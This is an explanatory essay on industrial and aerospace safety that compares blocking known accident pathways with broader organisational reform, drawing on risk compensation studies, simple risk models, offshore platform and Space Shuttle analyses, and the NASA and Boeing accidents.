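Blocking one pathway to an accident leaves the others open. Suppose a plant has ten pathways to an explosion, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening in a year, for a total risk of about 1 in 100 a year. Blocking one pathway removes a tenth of that risk and raises the average wait for an explosion from about 100 years to about 111. An explosion is still very likely eventually. If the blocked pathway had accounted for half of the risk, the average wait would have doubled.

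On the strong reading, managers or workers feel safer after the plant blocks the pathway, and they cut corners elsewhere until the total risk is back at 1 in 100. The measure's only benefit, if any, is then more output.

Supporting the weak reading requires evidence that other pathways exist and carry a substantial share of the risk. Bhopal provides some evidence, because a similar leak had occurred there a year earlier without catastrophic consequences and the auditors had found several leaking valves. This makes another accident plausible, though nobody knows how soon it would have happened.

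Establishing the strong reading requires comparing behaviour and total accidents with and without the safety measure. Continued accidents are not enough evidence, because they would also occur under the weak reading. A rise in risk after a fix is not enough either, because budgets may have kept shrinking for unrelated reasons.

### Do people use up the safety they gain?

Risk compensation means that people who are better protected behave less carefully. Researchers have studied it mostly in drivers and cyclists. Risk homeostasis is a more extreme theory, in which people have a preferred level of perceived risk and take more chances whenever they feel safer than that. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn*, a study from the COVID-19 pandemic, distinguishes between the two. It found that people stood closer to someone wearing a mask, but that this compensation was at best partial.

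Rasmussen cited a German experiment with antilock brakes, which stop a car's wheels from locking when the driver brakes hard. An analysis of past crashes had predicted that these brakes would cut severe crashes in Germany by 10 to 15 per cent. Researchers then randomly assigned Munich taxi drivers to cars with or without them and collected accident data from 1981 to 1983. Overall crash rates did not differ between the two groups, although the types of crashes did. *Improved safety through improved technical measures*, which describes the experiment, lists six ways drivers compensated, such as paying less attention because they felt safer. Random assignment makes this unusually good evidence for the strong reading, though only for taxi drivers in one city.

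Later American data are more mixed. NHTSA, the US road safety agency, analysed crashes from 1995 to 2007 and found that antilock brakes had almost no net effect on fatal ones. Fatal crashes in which a car ran off the road rose by 9 per cent. But according to Consumer Reports' *Government study confirms ABS effectiveness, but mysteries linger* (2009), the same study found 6 per cent fewer non-fatal crashes for cars and 8 per cent fewer for light trucks, so drivers had not cancelled out the whole benefit.

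Drivers may also have been using the brakes wrongly. *The antilock braking system anomaly* argues that the evidence favours this explanation over risk compensation, in which drivers take less care because they trust the brakes. Early research had found that cars with antilock brakes killed fewer people outside the car, but that more of their own occupants died. A follow-up covering 1996 to 1998 found a much weaker pattern. That would make sense if drivers were learning to use the brakes, whereas risk compensation would give less reason to expect an improvement.

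Purdue News reports that a team tracked drivers in Washington State for five years from 1992 and concluded that the drivers' behaviour was enough to cancel the modest benefits of airbags and antilock brakes. The economist Sam Peltzman had argued in 1975 that American car safety standards had not made people safer overall, but *Give PrEP a chance*, an article on HIV prevention, reports that this result has since been proven wrong.

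Electronic stability control, which automatically brakes individual wheels to stop a skid, is a clear counterexample to the idea that drivers fully offset safety improvements by taking more risks. NHTSA associated it with a 23 per cent lower chance of a fatal crash for cars and 20 per cent for light trucks and vans. The difference from antilock brakes may be that drivers seldom notice stability control. *Societal perspectives on risk awareness and risk competence* argues that people compensate for safety features they can perceive, so they are tempted to drive faster with better brakes but not with a shatterproof windscreen.

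Most studies have not found that cyclists compensate for wearing a helmet by taking more risks, even though they can feel it on their heads. *Bicycle helmets and risky behaviour* (2019), a systematic review, covers 23 studies. Eighteen found no link between wearing a helmet and riskier behaviour, three had mixed results, and the two that supported compensation came from the same laboratory. *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking* (Gamble and Walker, 2016) did find a laboratory effect. Participants wore a helmet or a baseball cap, which they were told was there to hold an eye tracker, and those in helmets took more risks in a task where a helmet could not protect them. This does not show that cyclists in traffic take enough extra risk to cancel the helmet's protection.

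Education may also limit risk compensation. Randomised trials of male circumcision to prevent HIV found little or no increase in risky behaviour, but *Male Circumcision for HIV Prevention in High HIV Prevalence Settings* notes that the participants had received intensive health education.

All of this evidence is about individuals. Rasmussen's claim was also about organisations, for which the evidence comes mostly from single cases. One is the Air Force system with the misleading lamp. Marais and Leveson say that the spare valve made the engineers so confident that they saw no need to examine the wiring of the lamp, which was another safeguard. They also warn that a quick fix can reduce the pressure to look for a deeper cause.

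On this evidence, people sometimes offset part of a safety gain and occasionally all of it, so blocking a pathway will usually remove some risk. The case for changing organisations is therefore safer if it rests on the weak reading, which gives no reason to leave a known pathway open. A fix achieves less when more of the risk lies in the pathways it doesn't block.

### Making the limits visible

One of the three ways Rasmussen considered to keep work away from the safety limit was to widen the margin between normal practice and loss of control. He expected people to use up the extra margin. Safety would then depend on whether they could recover after crossing the limit, so a new design that gave them less time to recover could make the work more dangerous.

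An organisation can also campaign for a better safety culture, but Rasmussen thought this worked only as long as the campaign continued. In industries that were already fairly safe, he expected further progress to come mainly from changing the features of each workplace that shape what people do.

His preferred remedy was to identify the limits of safe operation, make them visible and let people practise working near them. He thought working close to a known limit could be safer than insisting on a large margin, which tends to shrink unpredictably under pressure. It could also be more efficient, so managers would have less reason to resist it.

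The Bhopal plant already had a visible limit, an alarm set at 11°C. Managers raised the setting to 20°C after they turned off the refrigeration, and the plant also stopped recording tank temperatures. A visible limit gives little protection if people under pressure to cut costs can move it. Marais and Leveson suggest tying safety goals to standards that an outside body sets and enforces, so that changes are harder to make or at least easier to notice.

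Someone also has to know where the limit is. Rasmussen believed analysts could work this out for plants with well-understood processes and technical barriers, but he called it a research question for less structured work. A known limit can protect against many pathways at once. An operator who saw that the tank at Bhopal was at 20°C instead of 5°C would have known it was dangerous without working out how water might get in.

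## When each approach removes more risk

An organisation with money for one more safety measure may have to choose between blocking known accident pathways and changing the conditions behind all of them. Simple arithmetic shows that the better choice depends largely on whether a few pathways account for most of the risk and whether barriers tend to fail together.

### A simple model

The model here is an illustration rather than an established formula, and its numbers are invented. Each pathway's risk is its chance of happening in a year multiplied by the harm it would do. The total risk is the sum over all pathways, including those nobody has listed. Blocking some of them removes this share of the total:

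share removed by blocking = s × e × (1 − q)

- s is the share of the total risk that lies in the pathways the organisation finds and blocks.
- e is how well the blocks work, from 0 (useless) to 1 (perfect).
- q is the share of the gain that people use up by adapting, for instance by taking more risks elsewhere.

A systemic measure removes a fraction r of the risk from every pathway. Blocking removes more risk when s × e × (1 − q) is greater than r.

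A fix removes no risk if e is zero or q is 1, however large s is. The Air Force's misleading lamp had an e of zero at best, and q may have been close to 1 in the Munich experiment with antilock brakes.

Suppose, though, that the blocks work perfectly and nobody adapts. A plant has 1,000 accident pathways that would all do the same harm, and a systemic measure would remove 20 per cent of the risk. If the pathways are equally likely, the plant has to block 200 of them to match that. But if the second most likely pathway is half as likely as the first, the third a third as likely, and so on, blocking the two most likely is enough.

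| Pathways blocked, most likely first | Risk removed if all are equally likely | Risk removed if likelihood falls as 1/rank |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2% | 20% |
| 10 | 1% | 39% |
| 100 | 10% | 69% |

The last column overstates the benefit of blocking, because it assumes the plant knows which pathways are most likely. Suppose its analysts find only a third of the pathways, and are no better at finding likely ones than unlikely ones. The top ten on their list would then account for about 18 per cent of the total risk on average, slightly less than the systemic measure would remove. The actual figure depends heavily on chance, because the most likely pathway alone accounts for 13 per cent and the analysts have a two in three chance of missing it. Real analysts are probably better than this at finding likely pathways, although the two hospital teams in the antibiotics study missed the most common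 one.

The plant can also do both. Once it has blocked the ten most likely pathways, the systemic measure removes 20 per cent of the remaining 61 per cent, or about 12 per cent of the original risk. The plant would have to block the next 16 pathways to remove as much. An industry that has already blocked its most common pathways is therefore closer to the case where all pathways are equally likely, and has more to gain from changing its organisations.

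The model leaves out cost, which could reverse any of these comparisons. It also assumes that a systemic measure works equally well on every pathway. A measure that removes 20 per cent of the risk from half the pathways, and none from the rest, may remove only 10 per cent overall.

### When barriers fail together

A small improvement in an organisation can have a large effect on accidents if each pathway has several barriers. Suppose a pathway has three barriers, each out of action 1 per cent of the time. If they fail independently, all three are out of action at once one millionth of the time.

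Suppose the organisation is in a poor state 10 per cent of the time, perhaps because it is short of staff, and each barrier fails 8 per cent of the time in that state and about 0.22 per cent of the time otherwise. The average failure rate is still 1 per cent. But in the poor state all three barriers fail together 0.08 × 0.08 × 0.08 of the time, or 512 times in a million. Since the poor state lasts a tenth of the time, the overall figure is about 51 in a million, and almost all of it comes from the poor periods.

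Inspectors who checked each barrier separately would find the same 1 per cent failure rate in both organisations. They could tell the organisations apart only by checking whether barriers fail at the same time. When one barrier is down in the second organisation, each of the others has about a 6.4 per cent chance of being down, compared with 1 per cent if failures were independent.

The organisation could improve its worst periods so that each barrier fails 4 per cent of the time instead of 8, or it could add another barrier of the same kind.

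| Barriers on the pathway | All fail, per million | After halving the failure rate in the poor state | After adding one more barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 6,000 | 644 |
| 2 | 644 | 164 | 51 |
| 3 | 51 | 6.4 | 4.1 |

Halving each barrier's failure rate in the poor state cuts the risk to about an eighth when there are three barriers, because their failure rates multiply, but only to 60 per cent when there is one. Systems with many barriers therefore gain most from a better organisation, as long as the organisation's bad periods weaken all the barriers at once.

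A fourth barrier does slightly better, cutting the risk about 12.5-fold, but only on its own pathway. If 100 equally risky pathways each had three such barriers, the organisation would have to add a fourth to 95 of them to match the systemic measure.

The amount of risk removed also depends on how the organisation improves. Making poor periods half as common but no less severe only halves the risk, whereas even a small cut in the failure rate during those periods, from 8 per cent to 7, removes a third of it. Managers who want to prevent several barriers from failing at once may therefore do better to set a minimum for the worst weeks, such as a staffing level below which work stops, than to improve the average week.

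A class-wide control could remove more risk than either approach if it doesn't depend on the organisation's state. Suppose the fourth barrier fails 1 per cent of the time whether or not the organisation is short of staff. It would then cut the risk a hundredfold, to about 0.5 in a million. A thick concrete wall comes close to this independence because it needs little attention from tired staff. The refrigeration at Bhopal was more dependent on the organisation, since managers could save money by switching it off.

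Some shared causes disable every barrier at once instead of making each one less reliable. Engineers often represent these with a beta factor, which is the share of a component's failures that also disable its backups. If one in 200 barrier failures disables all three barriers, they fail together about 51 times in a million, the same rate as in the example with the poor state. But a fourth barrier with the same weakness barely helps here, because the shared cause disables it too. The organisation has to remove the shared cause, such as a common power supply, or use a different kind of barrier.

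Risk analysts often leave out shared causes of failure. In *Probabilistic risk analysis for the NASA space shuttle*, Paté-Cornell and Dillon (2001) report that the risk software NASA was then developing did not treat common-cause failures properly. NASA had also ranked Shuttle parts by whether their failure alone could destroy the vehicle. Paté-Cornell and Dillon point out that a reliable part with no backup can be less dangerous than several parallel parts that often fail, especially if they fail together. Two trial studies found that parts outside the most critical category could contribute as much as 30 per cent of the risk of losing a Shuttle.

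Extra barriers can also create new dangers. The Shuttle had several auxiliary power units, and each one added to the risk that hydrazine fuel would leak and cause a fire or explosion. The calculation for a fourth barrier includes its benefit but not this kind of harm.

### Better checks or more steel

In *Organizational Aspects of Engineering System Safety* (1990), Elisabeth Paté-Cornell, a risk analyst at Stanford University, compared organisational and technical ways to make offshore oil platforms safer. She estimated that, for platforms that stand on a steel frame, improving design review would cost about a hundredth as much as achieving the same gain in safety by adding steel. She described such estimates as coarse.

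The Ship Structure Committee's *The Role of Human Error in Design, Construction, and Reliability* (1994) works through an example from her research with the engineer Robert Bea. It assumes that 20 per cent of platforms start with a design error: 10 per cent in the foundation, 7 per cent in the jacket and 3 per cent in the deck. A fifth of these errors are severe. Some are gross errors, which nobody would defend once they saw them, and others are errors of judgement, such as a doubtful reading of uncertain soil data.

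Three people then have a chance to catch each error. The lead engineer misses 55 per cent of severe gross errors, the engineering manager 20 per cent and the constructor 30 per cent. Multiplying these rates gives about a 3 per cent chance that all three miss the same error. The company corrects nine in ten of the severe gross errors they find, so it removes about 87 per cent of them overall. It removes only about 7 per cent of minor errors of judgement, partly because these are hard to spot and partly because the people who made them may defend them.

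Most foundation errors are errors of judgement, because soil varies so much. As a result, about 1 foundation in 100 still has a severe design error after the review. Experts estimate that such a foundation has a 3.5 per cent chance of failing each year, a thousand times the chance for one without a design error. These foundations therefore account for 86 per cent of the risk of foundation failure.

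The example then supposes that an outside body checks the designs more thoroughly.

| Part of the platform | Failures per 10,000 years, before | After better review | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation | 4.2 | 2.2 | 47% |
| Jacket | 6.1 | 4.7 | 22% |
| Deck | 10.5 | 10.3 | 2% |
| Total | 20.8 | 17.2 | 17% |

The Ship Structure Committee gives the overall reduction as 22 per cent, but its starting total of 22 failures per 10,000 years is higher than the sum of the three parts that make it up.

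Better review removes a larger fraction of the risk in some places than in others, unlike the measure in the simple model, which removes the same fraction everywhere. The deck carries about half the risk, and better review barely reduces it, because the main threat to the deck is how people run the platform, including errors that lead to fires and blowouts. The committee suggests redesigning the deck so that fires cannot spread, which would be a class-wide control. Organisational changes might also reduce the deck's risk, but they would have to reach the people operating the platform. In 1988 a fire on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea killed 167 people. Paté-Cornell (1993) concluded in *Learning from the Piper Alpha Accident* that most of the errors and questionable decisions behind it stemmed from the organisation's structure, procedures and culture.

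When the example includes errors in construction and operation as well as design, only 4 per cent of the failure probability involves no error. *Management Errors and System Reliability* (Paté-Cornell and Bea, 1992) similarly attributes only about 5 per cent to loads much higher than the platform was designed for. Risk assessments that assume the platform was built as specified will therefore concentrate on the wrong storms. But an error is not necessarily the organisation's fault, so these figures do not mean that management could remove 95 per cent of the risk.

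Most of the numbers come from expert judgement. The experts used data on past failures, but several inputs are labelled illustrative, and the distribution of construction errors is assumed to match that of design errors. Nobody measured how much an outside check reduces errors. If severe foundation errors were ten times less dangerous than the experts thought, the overall reduction would fall from 17 per cent to about 11. That change is far too small to offset a hundredfold difference in cost, so the preference for review over steel is more reliable than the individual numbers, provided the cost estimates are roughly right.

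The calculation also assumes that the three reviewers are independent of each other, and that errors in different parts and phases are too. In a company in a hurry, the lead engineer, manager and constructor may all skim the same drawings. Using the same inferior material throughout a platform, as in Leveson's example, would also break the independence assumption. If such shared causes are common, the calculation underestimates the risk, and probably also what a better-run company could gain.

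However, design review is a modest organisational change. It works on many pathways, but it is itself a barrier, and a company can buy it from outside without relaxing its schedule or changing what it rewards. The study is good evidence that companies should compare such checks with extra steel. It offers much less evidence on whether trying to change a company's culture would be worth the money.

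### The tiles that mattered most

Paté-Cornell's work on the Space Shuttle is better evidence for concentrating on particular pathways. After the Challenger accident, NASA asked her to analyse the risk from one part of the vehicle. *Stanford scholar looks at risk and reality* (Ruvinsky, 2003) reports that she chose the heat-shield tiles instead of the booster seals because she expected NASA to work on the seals anyway and wanted to "get the next one".

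She and her student Paul Fischbeck divided the Shuttle's surface into zones. As *Risk Management for the Tiles of the Space Shuttle* explains, they estimated four probabilities for each zone:

1. that a tile comes off, because of a poor bond or a hit by debris
2. that neighbouring tiles follow
3. that heat burns through the exposed skin
4. that this destroys a critical system underneath

A tile matters a lot only if every step towards an accident is reasonably likely, so the most critical tiles were not always in the hottest places. About 15 per cent of the tiles accounted for about 85 per cent of the risk. On average, a tile in this group carried about 32 times as much risk as one outside it. An inspector with time for only some of the tiles could reduce risk far more by starting with these.

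The study recommended inspecting the bonds of the most critical tiles and reinforcing the insulation on the fuel tank and boosters, which could break off and hit the tiles. It estimated that such measures could cut the probability of an accident caused by the tiles by about 70 per cent. But Paté-Cornell and Dillon report that the black tiles on the underside contributed only about 10 per cent of the Shuttle's total risk. If they accounted for roughly all the risk from tiles, the recommendations would have removed about 7 per cent of the total. This is a good result from protecting a small part of the surface, but a systemic measure that removed 20 per cent of the total would have achieved nearly three times as much.

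This study also relied on judgement, because only two tiles had failed in flight and neither loss had damaged the skin underneath. NASA had long distrusted partly subjective probabilities, but it had no better source for events this rare. The ranking of tiles may still be more reliable than the absolute risk estimates, because an error that affects every zone equally leaves the order unchanged.

A more serious limitation is that an analyst can only rank pathways that are in the model. The two trial studies on other Shuttle systems found that a few critical items accounted for most of the risk, but also found several important failure scenarios that NASA's earlier analyses had missed. Finding that a few known pathways account for most of the risk therefore does not show that the list of pathways is nearly complete.

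The tile problems were also partly organisational. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Paul Fischbeck's Study Alerted NASA that Disaster Could Result*, one technician had been spitting into the glue to make it harden faster, which weakened the bond. The official pull test missed some loose tiles, and only experienced technicians learned the better test of wiggling the tile. Inspecting the critical tiles would catch some of the weak bonds, while better training would improve the bonds on all the tiles. Responsibility was also divided between one NASA centre that looked after the tiles and another that looked after the tank whose insulation could hit them.

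Stanford Magazine's *Diagnosing the Shuttle Disaster* (2003) reports that managers at Kennedy Space Center specially tested some zones of tiles because of the report. These tests could prevent only accidents that begin with a loose tile. Keeping the insulation on the tank would also have protected other parts, including the edge of Columbia's wing. An engineering fix can therefore protect against pathways outside the original analysis if it removes a cause they share with the pathways analysed.

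The two studies suggest different conclusions mostly because they make different comparisons. Paté-Cornell compared an organisational check with strengthening the structure in the platform study, and compared individual tiles with each other in the Shuttle study. Neither study compares the best few fixes with the best organisational change on the same system.

The general method in *Finding and Fixing Systems Weaknesses* (Paté-Cornell, 2002) could compare systemic and event-specific measures. It calculates the risk with and without each proposed measure, then ranks the measures by cost-effectiveness. In Paté-Cornell's application to anaesthesia, most of the measures were organisational. The method does not favour either approach in advance, but it does not count a systemic measure's benefit in preventing accidents that are missing from the model.

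### Anticipation and resilience

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky suggested a rule that relies less on a complete model. His *Searching for Safety* (1988) distinguishes anticipation (predicting and preventing particular dangers) from resilience (coping with dangers once they appear and learning from them).

A hospital that stocks the antidote to a drug is anticipating an overdose of that drug, and the antidote helps with nothing else. An extra nurse on every shift would help less with the overdose, but would also help the hospital respond to a fire, a power cut or something nobody has thought of.

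Wildavsky favoured anticipation when people can predict a danger with confidence and know an effective remedy. When they lack either, he favoured relying more on resilience. He worried that societies waste resources on dangers that never arrive and have less left for those that do. In the simple model, anticipation works when s and e are both high, which requires finding the pathways that matter and having blocks that work.

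Wildavsky's distinction concerns whether people act before or after a danger appears, while the one between event-specific and systemic measures concerns how many pathways a measure affects, so the two do not match exactly. Lifeboats, for example, provide resilience but are equipment rather than an organisational change. Slack in a ferry's timetable prevents some rushed mistakes and gives the crew time to recover from others. Wildavsky's rule therefore supports broad measures when prediction is poor, but does not require them to be organisational.

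Resilience has a limit, since people can only learn from a disaster if they survive it. Trial and error suits a hospital with many minor drug errors much better than a reactor, where one failure could make a region uninhabitable. A reactor needs its containment in place before an accident. Spare capacity, such as the extra nurse, is also as easy to cut as inspections and training after a quiet year.

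### What "robust" means

A measure is robust, in the sense used here, if it performs tolerably under many assumptions about the pathways nobody has listed. Safety scientists can therefore call systemic measures more robust without claiming that they always remove more risk. A robust measure can still be the worse choice when every pathway has been listed.

Suppose blocking the ten worst pathways on a list would remove 39 per cent of the listed risk, as in the earlier example, and a systemic measure would remove 20 per cent of all risk if it worked.

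| Share of risk that is unlisted | Block the top ten | Systemic measure, if it works | Both, if the systemic measure works |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 20% | 51% |
| Half | 20% | 20% | 36% |
| Four-fifths | 8% | 20% | 26% |

The two approaches remove about the same amount of risk when half of it is unlisted. Benjamin and colleagues thought a careful assessment of the Shuttle just before the Challenger accident would have missed roughly four-fifths of the risk. Someone who has no idea how complete the list is and wants to avoid the worst result should choose the systemic measure, because it always removes at least 20 per cent of the risk.

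Someone who wants to avoid a large missed opportunity could reasonably choose the blocks. If the list is complete, the systemic measure removes 19 percentage points less risk than the blocks, whereas the blocks remove only 12 points less than the systemic measure even if four-fifths of the risk is unlisted. Calling a measure "robust" therefore requires a standard, such as removing at least 10 per cent of the risk whatever the list has missed. The systemic measure meets that standard in every row of the table, but the blocks fall short in the bottom row.

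These comparisons assume that the systemic measure works. If a reform has only an even chance of removing 20 per cent of the risk and otherwise does nothing, it removes 10 per cent on average, and blocking the top ten pathways does better on average until about three-quarters of the risk is unlisted. The reform may also remove no risk at all, which is worse than any result in the column for the blocks. A systemic measure may work even when the pathways are unknown, but only if managers can change the organisation, and for some organisations that may be the greater uncertainty.

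## When the pathway was fixed and the organisation was not

Writers who argue for changing organisations most often cite NASA and Boeing. At each, engineers repaired the fault behind one disaster, and another accident then happened in a different way. If the accidents had the same organisational cause, repairing the fault alone was not enough. But both also tried to reform themselves, so their histories raise doubts about organisational change as well.

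### The booster seals

The Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped past an O-ring, a rubber ring meant to seal a joint in the right-hand booster. The presidential inquiry, known as the Rogers Commission, blamed both the joint and the way NASA had decided to launch.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) recounts the decision to launch Challenger. The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended a delay because of the cold and discussed it with NASA by telephone for two and a half hours. One NASA manager asked whether they wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol's managers then conferred privately, voted without their engineers and withdrew the recommendation. The engineers had been asked to show that the launch was unsafe,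 instead of having to show that it was safe as they normally did, and nobody had tested how cold affected erosion of the seals.

NASA spent 32 months redesigning and testing the boosters. The Shuttle then flew 110 times without a booster destroying it. If the risk had stayed at 1 in 25 flights, the rate up to and including Challenger, the chance of such a run would have been about 1 per cent. The repair almost certainly removed most of the risk from that pathway.

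NASA also moved control of the Shuttle programme to headquarters, appointed new directors at three of its centres and created a central safety office. The Rogers Commission had wanted the office to have direct authority over safety throughout the agency, but NASA let each centre keep its own safety staff, who reported to the centre's director.

Much of this reform did not last. The end of the Cold War weakened the political case for human spaceflight, and the Shuttle's budget lost 40 per cent of its purchasing power in about a decade. NASA cut its safety staff and gave more work to contractors, including some safety oversight. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that schedule pressure and an ineffective safety programme had returned by 2003.

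The board also thought the reforms had encouraged overconfidence, because people at NASA took the number of changes since Challenger as a reason to trust the system. This resembles risk compensation, except that the reassurance came from a reorganisation instead of a device.

### The foam

About 82 seconds into Columbia's last flight, in January 2003, foam from the fuel tank hit the shuttle's left wing. Foam from the same part of the tank had come off on about 10 per cent of the flights for which NASA had visible evidence. In October 2002 a large piece had damaged part of a booster. Managers had set a deadline for fixing the problem, then postponed the deadline until after Columbia's flight.

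Engineers learned of the strike the day after launch and wanted images of the wing. Managers cancelled the first request because it had not gone through the proper channels. They told the engineers to demonstrate a "mandatory need" for images, but only the images could have shown how serious the damage was.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board compared the two accidents in detail:

| | Challenger | Columbia |
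|---|---|---|
| Earlier warning | In January 1985, hot gas eroded the main seal and reached the backup | In October 2002, a large piece of foam damaged part of a booster |
| NASA's response | Closed the seal problem in its reporting system a month before the accident | Gave the October strike a lower status than earlier foam losses |
| Engineers' request | A limit on launch temperature | Images of the wing |
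| Safety staff | Nobody thought to invite them to the telephone conference | They attended meetings, but only listened and agreed |

Booster engineers had expressed growing concern in a series of documents before Challenger, but the board found no similar documents about the foam before Columbia. It still concluded that NASA's management practices were "as much a cause of the accident as the foam".

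A better booster seal could not have saved Columbia, which shows that blocking one pathway leaves others open. A tank that kept its foam would also have prevented the accident, so Columbia does not show that only a change in the organisation could have done so. However, Dulac and colleagues report that every attempt to stop the foam shedding had failed and that engineers still did not fully understand the problem after two decades.

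The board made 29 recommendations covering both the equipment and the organisation, and NASA had to carry out 15 of them before flying again. Graham Warwick reported in FlightGlobal that the board did not trust "renewed post-accident vigilance" to keep the Shuttle safe for more than a few years. The Shuttle flew 22 more missions without a loss before it retired in 2011. Even if the risk had stayed at its earlier rate of 2 losses in 113 flights, the chance of 22 safe flights would have been about two in three, so the record is too short to show whether the second round of reforms worked.

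### How a fault becomes normal

The normalisation of deviance, in which people come to see a shortcut or fault as normal because no disaster follows, is an idea from the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the Challenger decision. At NASA it worked roughly like this:

1. A part behaved in a way its design did not allow.
2. Engineers analysed the problem, decided that the Shuttle could tolerate it and let the next flight go ahead.
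3. When the problem recurred, they treated it as expected.
4. When it got worse, they compared it with earlier flights instead of the original design.

After Challenger, NASA introduced the reassuring term "in-family" for anomalies within its previous experience. It wanted unfamiliar problems to get more attention, but familiar ones, such as foam, got less as a result.

This can happen without anyone knowingly taking a risk. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) contrasts Vaughan's account with that of the "amoral calculator", a manager who knows the danger and accepts it for some other benefit. The threat of punishment might deter such a manager, but it would do much less to stop people who sincerely believe a launch is safe. Their replacements would work from the same reassuring records.

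Past success is weak evidence of safety when accidents are rare. A vehicle with a 1 in 25 chance of disaster on each flight would still complete 24 flights safely about 38 per cent of the time. The shuttle had completed 24 flights safely before the Challenger disaster, but that record could not rule out a risk far higher than the 1 in 100,000 that NASA's management claimed.

But engineers also have to learn which faults are harmless. NASA could not have flown the Shuttle if each of its thousands of known problems had stopped the programme. It did stop launches, sometimes for months, when it found damaged wiring or cracked parts that clearly threatened the vehicle. Vaughan's theory explains how people can come to accept a dangerous fault. It is less useful for telling dangerous faults from harmless ones beforehand, though tracking trends across flights might help. The board found that NASA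 had no systematic way of tracking such trends before either Challenger or Columbia.

### Boeing's software and the missing bolts

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, a control program called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false readings from a sensor. Boeing had added MCAS to compensate for the effect of larger engines on the aircraft's handling. During development, Boeing gave the program more power over the aircraft while making it depend on a single sensor.

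Barkett and colleagues trace these choices to competition with Airbus. Updating the 737 was faster and cheaper than designing a new aircraft, and it spared airlines expensive simulator training. Boeing's own employees did much of the safety analysis for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator.

Regulators grounded the aircraft. Boeing rewrote the software so that it compared two sensors and no longer pushed the nose down repeatedly, and the FAA cleared the aircraft to fly in November 2020. Congress passed a law that year to reform certification and ordered a review of Boeing's safety culture. In 2021 Boeing began running a voluntary safety management system, a formal process for finding hazards and checking that remedies work.

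On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX operated by Alaska Airlines as it climbed through about 14,800 feet. The panel was a door plug, which fills an opening where some versions of the aircraft have an emergency exit. Eight of the 177 people aboard had minor injuries. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, found that four bolts had been missing since the aircraft left the factory, a fault unrelated to MCAS.

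The NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025) traces the missing bolts to September 2023, when workers at Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington, opened the plug to repair some rivets. Nobody created the required record of the removal. Someone closed the plug the next day without the bolts, when no specialist allowed to close it was on duty. Without a record, inspectors did not know to check the plug, and insulation soon hid the fact that the bolts were missing.

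Boeing had known for at least ten years that workers had trouble with its procedure for removing parts. It had substantially revised the instructions 11 times between 2013 and 2023. The FAA had accepted the company's attempts to correct the problem, but workers still found the instructions too complicated.

The response to the earlier crashes may have made matters worse. Boeing cut production and staff after the grounding, and the pandemic led to further losses. When it increased production in 2022, it hired many people who had never worked in manufacturing. The NTSB found that Boeing had not assessed the risks of relying on a less experienced workforce. The aftermath of an accident can therefore weaken an organisation in new ways, even if it repairs the original fault.

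In February 2024, Congress's expert panel reported a "disconnect" between senior managers and other staff over safety, and found that employees who checked aircraft doubted whether they could raise concerns without retaliation (Koenig, 2024). Constant changes to training and procedures had also confused staff. The panel had started work before the plug blew out (AviationPros, *FAA Panel Review Indicates Gaps in ‘Boeing’s Safety Journey’*, 2024), so it was not simply looking for an explanation of that accident. However, it concentrated on the unit that did certification work for the FAA, not on the factory.

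There is little evidence about the culture in the factory. The NTSB planned to survey Boeing staff in October 2024 but postponed the survey when workers went on strike. It later cancelled the survey because the answers would no longer have described conditions in 2023. In interviews, most of the production workers who mentioned pressure did not think it was excessive, while some feared reprisals if they complained. The NTSB concluded that it could not assess Boeing's safety culture or determine whether workers had been under harmful pressure.

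The door plug accident is therefore better evidence of failures in training, record-keeping and oversight than of a bad safety culture. Those failures could affect many parts of an aircraft. NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy argued in *Opening Remarks on the Investigation into the In-Flight Separation* that they could just as easily have caused other defects. Investigators found other irregularities in the few factory records they examined for the area around the plug.

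It is less clear that the door plug failure and the MAX crashes shared a cause. The door plug failure involved faulty assembly, while the crashes involved a faulty design, and problems with the removal procedure began years before the crashes. Production pressure may have contributed to both, but the NTSB did not establish that. Eleven revisions to one procedure also show that a company can repeatedly try to fix a broad problem without succeeding.

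Boeing and its supplier Spirit AeroSystems have designed a plug with extra catches that hold it even without the bolts. Workers cannot fit the cabin wall panel until the catches are engaged. In May 2025 Boeing expected to start installing these plugs on new aircraft in 2026, once the FAA had certified them. According to the FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024), the agency agreed with all 53 of the expert panel's recommendations, 44 of which were for Boeing alone. Some of the FAA's planned improvements to its own oversight are not due until March 2028. As of 2026, it is too early to tell whether this round of changes has worked, and a year or two without an accident would be little evidence that it had.

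### Repeated events in hospitals

Hospitals have enough serious incidents to show whether the same kinds keep happening. After such an incident, staff often carry out a root cause analysis, meant to find the underlying causes and propose remedies. In a 2017 study, Kellogg and colleagues reviewed 302 of these analyses from eight years at a large American academic hospital. Staff had proposed remedies in only 106 of them. Training made up 20 per cent of the remedies, process changes almost as much, and reminders to follow existing policy 15 per cent. Several types of incident happened again despite repeated analyses.

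Repeat incidents alone do not show that the remedies failed. If a hospital left objects inside patients eight times in four years, and a new way of counting instruments cut that to four, it would still have repeat incidents. To measure the effect, researchers would need the number of operations in each period and the rate at comparable hospitals.

Most of the remedies were also weak. A reminder does not physically block a pathway or give a tired nurse more time. The study is a good reason to distrust training and reminders, but it does not compare a well-designed device with a change in staffing or culture.

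### What a second accident can prove

NASA and Boeing are well-known examples partly because they had another accident. Suppose 200 organisations each have a serious accident. Half repair only the immediate fault, and half also reform their management. Over the next 20 years, 20 organisations in each group have another serious accident. Reform made no difference, but a writer could still collect 20 true stories about organisations that repaired only the fault and had another accident. The 80 that repaired only the fault and had no further serious accident would attract little attention.

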